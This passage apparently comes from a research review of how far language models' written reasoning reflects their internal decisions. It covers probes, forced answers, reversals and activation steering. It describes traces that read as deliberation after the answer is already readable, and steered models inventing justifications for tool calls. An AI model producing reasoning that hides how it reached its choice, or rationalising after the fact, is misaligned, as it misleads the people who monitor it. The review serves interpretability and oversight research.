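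Forced answers may also repeat what the trace has just stated. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models arithmetic solutions that were correct except for the final answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in only about 1%. In the promise example, a small model might write "so it seems permissible" while still comparing the arguments. If forced to answer at that point, it might copy the word "permissible", and the sequence would then show a switch that reflects the wording of one tentative sentence.

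Copying can make an answer look settled only after the trace has stated it, so it can't easily explain why an answer forced before any reasoning would match the final one. But such early agreement is not universal. Garcia's own tests during generation found early commitment to the final answer in fewer than 5% of arithmetic cases.

Sampling also adds noise. Suppose the probability of "permissible" is 0.8 at every point in a 40-sentence trace, so the reasoning has no effect on the stance. If the experimenter draws one answer at each of the 41 cuts, neighbouring answers will differ 32% of the time, giving about 13 switches on average. Hold-for-3 smoothing removes most of them, but if the first answer is "permissible", there is still a 22% chance that "impermissible" comes up three times in a row somewhere and counts as a sustained change.

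Datta and colleagues avoid this on multiple-choice and numeric questions by recording the most probable answer at each cut instead of drawing one. They do sample search queries, and they count two queries as the same if their meanings are similar enough by some measure, so some of the switches on that task may be rerun noise. But taking the most probable answer, like using temperature 0, can hide a large shift in the stance and exaggerate a trivial one.

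Recording the whole distribution solves this problem. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a test that forced 100 answers at every sentence and compared the distributions before and after it. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a distribution p after the sentence and q before it can be written as

D = Σ(a) p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a))

If a sentence raises the probability of "permissible" from 0.55 to 0.95, D is 0.41, but the most probable answer stays the same. If another sentence raises it from 0.49 to 0.51, the most probable answer switches, but D is only 0.0008. Counting switches would rank the second sentence above the first, even though it changes the probability much less.

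Shifts of this kind seem to be common. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared forced answers on forecasting questions with the answers the model most often gave after reasoning freely. The two matched on 67% of the test questions. On about two thirds of questions, the reasoning concentrated more of the probability on the leading answer, making the model more likely to repeat an answer it already favoured. This is also a change of stance, even though the leading answer stays the same.

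Researchers can also cut the trace and ask the model directly how confident it is in the final answer. Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, according to *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a forum post on the same subject. The post points out that a model could recognise the question as an audit and report a plausible number. Even without such a strategy, stated confidence can stay close to its maximum whether or not the model is right, as it did in the Llama test by Hiremath and Hiremath. The probabilities of the answers are a better measure when researchers can read them.

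Even a complete record of these probabilities shows only what the model would answer if it had to stop. *Thought Anchors* notes that sentences containing calculations shifted forced answers the most, but that earlier sentences may already have determined those calculations. In the promise example, the model might write "I should consider what the friend is relying on" while its forced answer is still "permissible". The answer might switch only three sentences later, when the trace describes the friend waiting at the station. Forced answering would make the station description look like the cause, although the earlier sentence had made that description likely. Measuring the earlier sentence's effect requires resampling, in which the model continues from that sentence many times and finishes its reasoning before each answer.

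## Comparing the written reasoning with the answer readable inside the model

Forcing an answer interrupts the model, which can change the result. With an open model, researchers can let the trace run uninterrupted and examine the activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer for every token. Suppose the activations already point to "impermissible" while the text on the promise question is still comparing the money with the friend's plans. *Reasoning Theater* calls such text performative, because it reads as deliberation although the final answer can already be read from the model. In a plain-language summary of the paper, the researchers explain that the word does not imply deception. Training rewards traces that lead to correct answers, and a trace can lead to one without revealing when the answer settled.

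The study tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test whose questions can often be answered from recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

### Training a probe on partial traces

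A probe that saw only complete traces in training could learn to look for the answer near the end, where the text usually states it. The researchers avoided this by training on traces cut at random points:

1. Let the model answer a question, and save both the trace and the final letter.
2. Record the activations of one layer for every token.
3. Choose a random point in the trace and give the probe only the activations up to that point.
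4. Adjust the probe so that it gives more probability to the final letter.
5. Repeat this over many questions and cutting points, and train a separate probe for each layer.

The probe learns which tokens to take into account, which is why the researchers call it an attention probe. In its simplest form, with h(t) for the activations at token t, it computes

w(t) = exp(u · h(t)) / Σ(s) exp(u · h(s))

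v = Σ(t) w(t) h(t)

and then turns v into probabilities for A, B, C and D. Training sets the vector u, which decides how much weight each token receives, and the final conversion from v to probabilities. The model's own weights stay the same.

On 528 MMLU questions held out from the probe's training, the best probe for R1, an attention probe, predicted R1's final answer letter 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that used one token at a time reached only 31.9%. Information about the answer is therefore present at some tokens and absent at most others, and the attention probe has to locate those tokens. Its output shows what can be recovered from everything the model has processed so far, which is not quite the same as an opinion the model holds at each moment.

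The researchers also trained a probe on randomly assigned letters, and it scored 28.2%. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out existing information rather than solving the questions itself. This is weak evidence, because no classifier could learn to predict real answers from random letters. The results on GPQA-Diamond are better evidence. The R1 probe was trained only on MMLU, but it predicted R1's answers to these much harder questions 67.8% of the time, again averaged over all positions.

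### What the performativity figures measure

To find out when the text reveals the answer, the researchers gave the same partial traces to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the words. It had to infer which letter the model would choose, or reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. The researchers also forced R1 and GPT-OSS to answer at the same points. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers matched the final letter with high accuracy from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods started much lower and rose together.

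The paper summarises this in a performativity rate. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace, and then averaged the difference between the slopes of two curves:

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
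| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate of 0.417 measures how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises over a trace than the probe's. It does not mean that 42% of the text is performative. If position runs from 0 at the start of a trace to 1 at the end, the average slope of each accuracy curve equals its total rise. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% and the monitor's from 42% to 96%, the rises are 0.12 and 0.54, and the rate is the difference, 0.42.

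The rate can therefore be near zero even when the text lags behind the activations. If the probe were 30 points ahead of the monitor from beginning to end, the two slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero. According to the paper, the probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead of the monitor on GPQA-Diamond, so R1's rate of 0.012 indicates a nearly constant gap rather than no gap.

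The monitor's instructions also affect the gap. The researchers told the monitor not to solve the question, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. These rules suit a measure of what the text discloses, but a capable reader could often predict R1's answer to an easy factual question by solving it. A large gap on MMLU therefore means that the text had not yet clearly indicated an answer, even if the answer was easy to guess.

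R1's rate was about 35 times higher on MMLU than on the harder GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS's was only about twice as high. The MMLU-trained probe transferred less well to GPQA-Diamond for GPT-OSS, averaging 50.7% accuracy, but forced answering, which doesn't use the probe, gave nearly the same ratio. "Easy questions produce performative reasoning and hard ones produce genuine reasoning" is therefore a fair summary of R1's results but only a rough one of GPT-OSS's.

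Comparing models of different sizes also tests the role of difficulty, because the same questions are harder for smaller models. The researchers trained probes on four models that had learned to imitate R1, and the average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.4% for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) to 73.4% for the largest (32 billion). The small models' answers became readable later in the trace, presumably because these models could recall fewer answers directly.

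Forced answers are sometimes more accurate than probes. When the two disagreed early in R1's MMLU traces, the forced answer was more often right about the final letter, while the probe was more often right for GPT-OSS on MMLU. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. The researchers suspect that these answers followed whatever calculation was in progress, which resembles the copying that Garcia found. A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't interrupt the trace.

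The researchers then tested how much the later text contributed. They stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it saved 33% with no loss. Most of the text after the probe became confident therefore did not affect accuracy, although on MMLU the later text occasionally corrected an answer.

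### Reversals in confident and less confident traces

If the answer is already readable when the model writes "wait, let me reconsider", the phrase can hardly record a change of mind. To see how often this happens, the researchers had Gemini mark every step at which a trace backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. They then separated the traces in which the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it:

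| Model, on MMLU | Traces confident throughout | Reversals per step in these | Reversals per step in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

At R1's rates, a 50-step trace would contain one reversal if the probe was confident throughout and a little over two if it was not. Reversals are therefore about twice as common when the model's answer is less certain, which supports the researchers' view that they reflect uncertainty to some degree.

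The table does not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that reversals occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probes show large shifts. R1's overall rate of 0.038 reversals per step implies that the less confident traces contained roughly 72% of all steps and 85% of all reversals. If reversals were unrelated to confidence, those traces would have contained 72% of the reversals. For GPT-OSS, the less confident traces contained about 84% of steps and 90% of reversals. Traces in the less confident group also don't necessarily show large shifts, since the group would include a trace in which the probe stayed at 80% throughout.

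The more direct test is whether reversals in the text occur near shifts in the probe's output. The researchers defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between two steps, and looked for reversals within ten steps of it. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, which would be consistent with the text reporting an internal change that had already occurred. But this pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, where genuine changes should be more frequent, and R1's reversals did not reliably precede shifts on either benchmark.

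For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. On GPQA-Diamond, reconsiderations were less common after shifts, and in some comparisons the reconsideration seemed to come before the shift. The results also changed considerably with the window size and the threshold for counting a shift. The researchers conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between shifts and reconsiderations, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "almost exclusively" in the abstract.

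When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the same answer stayed above 90%. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at the same point. The second trace looks like a real correction, but a reader could not have told from the text alone that the probe's prediction would change only in that case.

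### Changes of strategy in a million traces

A reversal can coincide with a real shift and still make the answer worse. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used more than a million traces to test whether reversals help. They trained small models with reinforcement learning and saved copies during training. Each copy answered every problem eight times at each of four temperatures. The problems were mathematics questions from the MATH-500 test, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car.

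A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and also revised the plan in substance, for instance by dropping one method for another. GPT-4o judged the second condition and recorded no shift in unclear cases. On 20 traces, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time, so even people find it hard to tell whether a trace changes course.

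By this definition, shifts occurred in 6.3% of all traces, but the rate depended heavily on the task:

| Model and task | Traces | With a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
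| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 160,000 | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 160,000 | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

About 70% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. This explains much of the gap in the paper's headline comparison for the smallest model, where traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time and traces without one 16.4%. The mathematics results are more informative. About 3% of the mathematics traces contained a shift, and accuracy was much lower in those traces.

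Harder problems explain part of the remaining gap. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared responses to the same mathematics problem, a shift was associated with a drop in accuracy of 5 to 8 percentage points instead of 18 to 38. Even the smaller drop does not show that shifting did harm, because a trace that has gone wrong early is more likely to contain both a shift and a wrong final answer. The shift might have rescued a few such traces that would otherwise have failed. On crosswords, the apparent benefit of shifting was no longer distinguishable from zero in the same kind of comparison.

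The prompts also encouraged reversals. The crossword instructions were to begin the next attempt with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed. The mathematics instructions were to repeat the steps after finding an error, but they also set a hard limit of 750 tokens, so a model that started again halfway through could easily run out of tokens.

As a check, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro applied the same definition to DeepSeek-R1. The shift rate on MATH-500 is 0.00% to 0.25% in the paper's text but 4.7% to 5.2% in the appendix table. In the same table, R1's accuracy without a shift is only 53% to 56%, below that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Something about the set-up probably kept R1 from reasoning normally, so these figures add little evidence.

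### Telling the model to reconsider

In another experiment, the models answered each problem twice, the second time with a sentence telling them to reconsider and think step by step. On mathematics, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose by 8.41 points. This number covers all the mathematics responses, although the paper's introduction presents it as a gain under high uncertainty. Across a larger set of responses, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the 20% with the highest uncertainty and by 5.8 points for the rest.

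The published counts also show how many answers changed in each direction:

| Model, on mathematics | Accuracy before → after | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% → 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% → 61.1% | 17% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% → 40.0% | 37% | 22% |

When asked to reconsider, the smallest model changed correct answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose, because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. Llama's accuracy fell. A request to reconsider evidently changes many answers, but whether accuracy improves depends on the model and on how often it was wrong before.

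The larger gain among uncertain responses also calls for caution, because some of it may be regression to the mean. The researchers measured uncertainty on the first response, which depends partly on chance at temperatures above zero. They didn't compare the cue with a plain second attempt, so it is unclear how much the cue contributed. A regression that controlled for the problem and the first answer found almost no link between uncertainty and success on the second attempt in mathematics, although a smaller test with three other cues found a strong one.

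### How both results can hold

*Reasoning Theater* connects reversals with genuine uncertainty, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call them symptoms of unstable behaviour. The two conclusions sound opposed, but the studies measured different things:

| | *Reasoning Theater* | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 120 and 671 billion parameters | mainly 1.5 billion, some with 7 or 8 billion |
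| Room to reason | up to 30,000 tokens for R1 | 750 tokens on mathematics |
| What counts | any step that backtracks, reconsiders or reports a realisation | a whole trace with a cue word and a new plan |
| Compared with | the probe's confidence in the final answer | whether the final answer was correct |
| Main result | about twice as common per step in less confident traces | usually lower accuracy |

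The difference in units is enough to explain why reversals look common in one study and rare in the other. At R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step, a 40-step trace would contain one or two reversals. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro would not have counted many of these, because they would be small corrections that leave the plan unchanged.

The outcomes are also compatible. On a hard question, a model's answer will be less certain, its trace will probably contain more reversals, and its final answer will more often be wrong. Reversals would then accompany both uncertainty and error without causing either. A shift in the probe can also reflect a real change in belief that leads to a wrong answer.

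One remaining disagreement is that, in the mathematics traces of Qwen2.5-1.5B, shifts were less common when uncertainty was high. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty as the average unpredictability of every next token, which includes the wording, while the probe's confidence concerns only the answer. The two measures can easily differ, because a model's wording might be hard to predict when its answer is fixed, or routine when its answer is still open.

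### Commitment at each step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether the text and the internal signal reach the answer at the same time. They studied nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens rather than the probe trained on final answers used in *Reasoning Theater*. The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it.

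Suppose a trace has ten steps, the probability passes 0.3 at step 3, and the text first mentions the correct answer at step 8. The two indicators agree on steps 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, so the agreement is 50%. Across all the models and tests, agreement averaged 61.9%.

This agreement figure tracks the correct answer, not the answer the model eventually gave, so a model that is wrong throughout scores 100% if the correct answer never appears internally or in the text. A passing mention of the correct answer also counts as arrival, even if the trace later rejects it. Some agreement would also occur by chance, since two unrelated indicators, each on half the time, would agree on 50% of steps.

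The logit lens estimates what the model is about to write. At the end of a step, that is usually the beginning of another sentence, so the answer can have a low probability even if the model has settled on it. Li and colleagues checked the readings against other methods and found them conservative. But some results look like artefacts. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was 0.895 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.897 for the 32-billion one, but only 0.193 for the 14-billion one. A detail of how the measure picks up the answer seems a more likely explanation than such a large difference in reasoning between similar models.

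Li and colleagues also classified the mismatches. In 58.0% of them, the internal signal hardly changed during the step, which they describe as text that continues after the model has committed to an answer. However, 85% of these steps occurred without what they call premature convergence, in which the internal signal settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it. This is hard to reconcile with a model that commits early and then writes many more steps of reasoning for show. In some of the mismatches, the text may instead have already mentioned the answer while the internal probability stayed low.

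The interventions are better evidence that much of this text is unnecessary. Replacing such steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing other steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting the trace at one of these steps also gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it at a random step. That evidence is weaker because these steps may come later in the trace, so cutting there would keep more of the reasoning.

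To test whether the internal signal influences the answer, Li and colleagues removed the component of the activations that corresponds to the correct answer. In one model, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases, on a sample of 20 problems. But the component comes from the part of the network that converts activations into words, so removing it from a late layer is almost guaranteed to lower the probability of writing that answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an early commitment caused the final choice.

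Li and colleagues' study seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater* on difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, R1's text kept pace with the probe on the questions that most needed reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues found lower agreement where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). Their correlation depends heavily on one set of planning puzzles, ProsQA, and the rank-order version is not statistically significant. On GPQA-Diamond, which both studies used, agreement was fairly high, between 0.695 and 0.812. The evidence that harder questions make traces less informative is therefore weak.

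### Questions without a correct answer

All three papers used only problems with a known correct answer. Some of MMLU's 57 subjects are moral or political, but even those questions have one option that counts as correct. The methods differ in how easily they would transfer to questions without a correct answer. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* predicts the model's own final answer, so researchers could train one on verdicts of "permissible" and "impermissible" without deciding which are right. Li and colleagues would have to track the model's final answer instead of the correct one. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report accuracy results, which require an answer key, and leave open whether their findings extend to open-ended reasoning.

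Guessing among four options with roughly balanced letters gives about 25% accuracy, but a probe for moral verdicts would need a different baseline. If a model answers "impermissible" to 80% of a set of dilemmas, a probe that always predicts "impermissible" is right 80% of the time without using any information from the activations about the particular case.

Rerun noise can also be mistaken for genuine reasoning. Suppose a model's traces on the promise question end in "permissible" 60% of the time and "impermissible" 40% of the time, and that the difference arises from chance word choices in the first few paragraphs. At the start, no probe can be right more than 60% of the time. As the random choices accumulate and the text begins to favour one side, both the probe and the monitor become more accurate. The performativity rate would be close to zero, which *Reasoning Theater* interprets as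 genuine reasoning. The text would have determined the verdict, but only through chance word choices. To tell this apart from a consistent effect of the arguments, researchers would have to run the same question many times and check whether the same considerations keep leading to the same verdict.

The link between reversals and uncertainty may well hold for moral verdicts too, since it fits the earlier finding that these verdicts were less stable where the traces showed checking. But a model's uncertainty about a question does not show where in the trace any change occurred.

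So when the model writes "wait, let me reconsider" about the promise and then concludes "impermissible", the phrase is modest evidence that its verdict was uncertain, but it does not show when the verdict changed. The activations may have favoured "impermissible" from the first sentence, or shifted several steps before or after the phrase. Even if a probe's reading changed exactly at the phrase, the phrase might not have influenced the verdict. Testing for that influence would require resampling the trace without the phrase.

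## Choices that can be predicted before the reasoning begins

Researchers can apply a probe before the trace begins as well as partway through it. Suppose a probe predicts "impermissible" from the activations at the end of the promise question, before the model has generated any reasoning, and the model later gives this verdict. The wording of the question may be enough to predict the verdict. Since a choice can be predictable before it is made, the probe's success doesn't show that the model had already decided.

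### Predicting tool calls

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model calls a tool, a function such as a weather lookup that other software runs for it. The paper tests two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Each prompt in the first, When2Call, contains a user's request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The second benchmark, built from BFCL, includes some requests that an available tool can meet and others that none can.

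For the activations x at one layer and one position, their probe computes

p(tool) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

Training sets the weights w so that p is high when the model went on to call a tool. The earliest position is just before the first reasoning token.

They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model called a tool than to a random case in which it did not, counting ties as half. For example, if the probe gives three cases with a call scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two cases without a call scores of 0.5 and 0.2, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is useful when one choice is rare, because a probe that always predicts the common choice gets only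 0.5, even though most of its predictions are correct.

Before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and 0.95 in three of the four combinations. About 5% of the way through the trace, the AUROC dropped, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

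The probe's accuracy implies that, on these prompts, whether the model calls a tool is fairly stable across runs. The activations before the reasoning are the same whichever trace the model then samples, so no probe could predict the choice from them this well if it usually depended on which words the model happened to sample. The model may still need its reasoning to arrive at the choice.

### What the prompt alone predicts

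Suppose a researcher asks 100 versions of the promise question. In half of them the user wants to break the promise for money, and in the other half because of a medical emergency. After reasoning, the model always answers "impermissible" in the first half and "permissible" in the second. A probe that detects the emergency in the question will predict these answers with an AUROC of 1 before the reasoning begins, even if the model would answer at random without reasoning. The probe detects the fact that the verdict will depend on, but the model may not yet have used that fact to reach a verdict.

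A text-only baseline tests for this by training a second classifier on the words of the prompt, without the activations, and checking how well it predicts the same choice. The main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues include no such baseline, which would be useful because the text of their prompts may itself predict the choice. An empty tool list, for example, makes a call very unlikely. In the BFCL test, the solvable and unsolvable requests come from separate subsets of the collection, so a probe might partly be detecting which subset a request came from.

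*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did include the baseline, and its result was very different. Qwen3-8B had to decide at each point in a group conversation whether to speak or stay silent. At moments when it should have stayed silent, it spoke 98.9% of the time with reasoning off and 23.2% with reasoning on.

A probe could also have scored well by detecting the type of scenario, because the moments for speaking came from constructed scenarios and many of the silent ones came from ordinary background dialogue. The researchers therefore compared moments within the same type of scenario. Their text-only baseline was a classifier that used word frequencies in the prompt. They chose each probe's layer without using the test data, since picking the best of many layers on the test data inflates the score.

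| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For three quarters of the trace, the activations predicted the choice about as well as the words of the prompt did. The method can detect an early choice when there is one, as Mendi and Bent showed by training a version of the model to answer directly. A probe on that version's activations at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text.

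The evidence for a late decision also has limits. It comes from 196 examples and only four positions along the trace, so the rise could have happened anywhere in the last quarter. The main test used short reconstructed conversations. On complete conversations, the early activations predicted the choice modestly better than the text did. The probe also used only one token position at a time. In *Reasoning Theater*, such a probe did far worse than one that could use the whole trace so far, so a weak result may mean that the information was at other tokens.

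The high reading at the end is less informative than it looks, because the model is about to write its choice. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer. They took puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved correctly and examined the token just before its reasoning first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time. Another, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Accuracy in identifying the final answer rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in the conclusion to 85.7% one token before.

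This pattern does not always hold. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with thinking on, and found that a probe using the whole trace so far predicted the final answer more accurately than the next candidate. A probe that succeeds before the reasoning starts is also unlikely to be detecting upcoming words, because the model is not about to write its answer. The more serious alternative explanation is that the probe relies on information in the prompt.

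A probe could beat a text-only baseline even if the model had not yet chosen. Word counts summarize a conversation crudely, and the model's activations should capture more of its meaning. Before the reasoning began, Mendi and Bent's probes could identify which of five kinds of help a conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, about half the time, compared with 20% by chance. That information could help predict a choice the model has yet to make. A stronger baseline would ask a separate language model to predict the choice from the prompt.

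### Changing the choice by steering

A probe can also succeed by using information that has no influence on the choice. Activation steering tests for influence by changing the activations while the model runs. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations just before the reasoning over cases in which the model called a tool, did the same for cases in which it did not, and took the difference:

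v = μ(tool) − μ(no tool)

They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. The researchers applied each push to 100 examples that had played no part in training the probe or computing v. With reasoning on, the strongest push changed these shares of the choices:

| Model and benchmark | Stopped a tool call | Produced a tool call |
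|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. This result also suggests that random variation between reruns contributed little. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports that steering along a probe's direction can change tool-use decisions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

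When steering changed the model's choice, its reasoning often adapted to the new one. In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the model's only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it had no way to play music and told the user so. With steering, it noted the same mismatch, then reasoned that the user might want the song and that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. The trace gives a reason for the tool call, but the model made the call because the researchers had altered its activations.

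Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the traces with and without steering. They classified 58 of the 62 tool calls that steering produced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call the same way. In 53 of those 58, the trace contained fabricated support for the call, such as a parameter value or an intention that the user had not expressed. In the other five, the trace acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it.

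Rationalisation describes the calls that steering stopped less well than the calls it produced. For the same model and benchmark, the judges agreed on 27 of the stopped calls. Of these, 18 mainly showed longer, more hesitant reasoning, and only seven contained a fluent argument for the new choice. The difference may come partly from the task. Steering produced calls in cases where the model had originally made none, often because no tool was suitable, and such a call is hard to justify without inventing something. The judges also knew which response had been steered and in which direction.

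These flips show that the direction can influence the choice, but not that the model had chosen before the reasoning, because the researchers computed the vector from early activations but added it while the model processed the prompt and throughout generation. The push could have changed the final decision directly or by changing the reasoning. Qwen3-4B's results suggest that it worked at least partly through the reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest push produced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning on but only 29% with it off. If the choice had been final before the reasoning, adding reasoning should not have made it easier to change.

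According to the published formula, a push of α = 1 would move the average "no tool" state to the average "tool" state. In the three combinations where the researchers tried α = 4, it changed only 3% to 16% of choices with reasoning on. They needed α = 12 to get the figures in the table, or α = 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. If the formula gives the vector's actual length, the early state along this direction is far from determining the choice.

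A more direct test would alter only the model's last activations before the reasoning and then let it reason without further interference. If the choice changed, the early state would have influenced it. To find out whether the choice was already final before the reasoning began, researchers would also have to change the reasoning and see whether the choice stayed the same.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether probes could predict a model's final answer before it began reasoning. The study used five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of two-option question. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, the probes predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.988 or more. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

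Cox and colleagues then took anachronism questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. Each of the five models changed its answer more than half the time, so different reasoning could overturn answers that had been almost perfectly predictable. The researchers treat whether reasoning can change an answer as a separate question from whether the answer formed early. In most cases, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis left the answer unchanged, so an answer can form without the reasoning and still be changed by it.

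Another of their tasks, judging whether a social interaction was acceptable, is closer to the promise question. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.993, and reasoning changed accuracy by less than three points in every model. For everyday moral judgments like these, the written reasoning apparently does little to determine the verdict. But these questions have accepted answers that may be easy to guess from the wording, so the result may not extend to dilemmas people disagree about.

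### Choosing to refuse or comply

Refusals have been tested with more repeated runs. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that models sometimes refuse by mistake. A probe on the first reasoning token predicted whether the final response would refuse the request, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95.

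The text control used only the first word of the reasoning and did little better than chance, so the first word does not reveal the outcome. But an opening such as "Okay" carries little information about any request, and the control did not test how well the words of the request would have predicted the refusal.

The researchers also measured how much the outcome varied after part of the reasoning:

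1. Generate eight reasoning traces for each prompt.
2. Cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
3. Sample eight final responses from each cut.
4. Compute the share q of refusals among the eight, and average 4q(1 − q) over the traces.

The result is 0 if all eight responses agree, and would average 0.875 if each response were equally likely to be a refusal or a compliance. At the 20% cut it was already below 0.2 for every model, so two responses from the same partial trace would differ at most about 11% of the time.

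Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely steers the model away from its early course. The variance alone can't establish this, because it only measures how much responses from the same cut differ. If all eight responses were refusals at 20% and all eight were compliances at 100%, the variance would be zero at both points even though the later reasoning had reversed the outcome. It would also be zero if four of the traces led firmly to refusal and the other four to compliance. In that case, the early reasoning rather than the prompt would have determined the choice.

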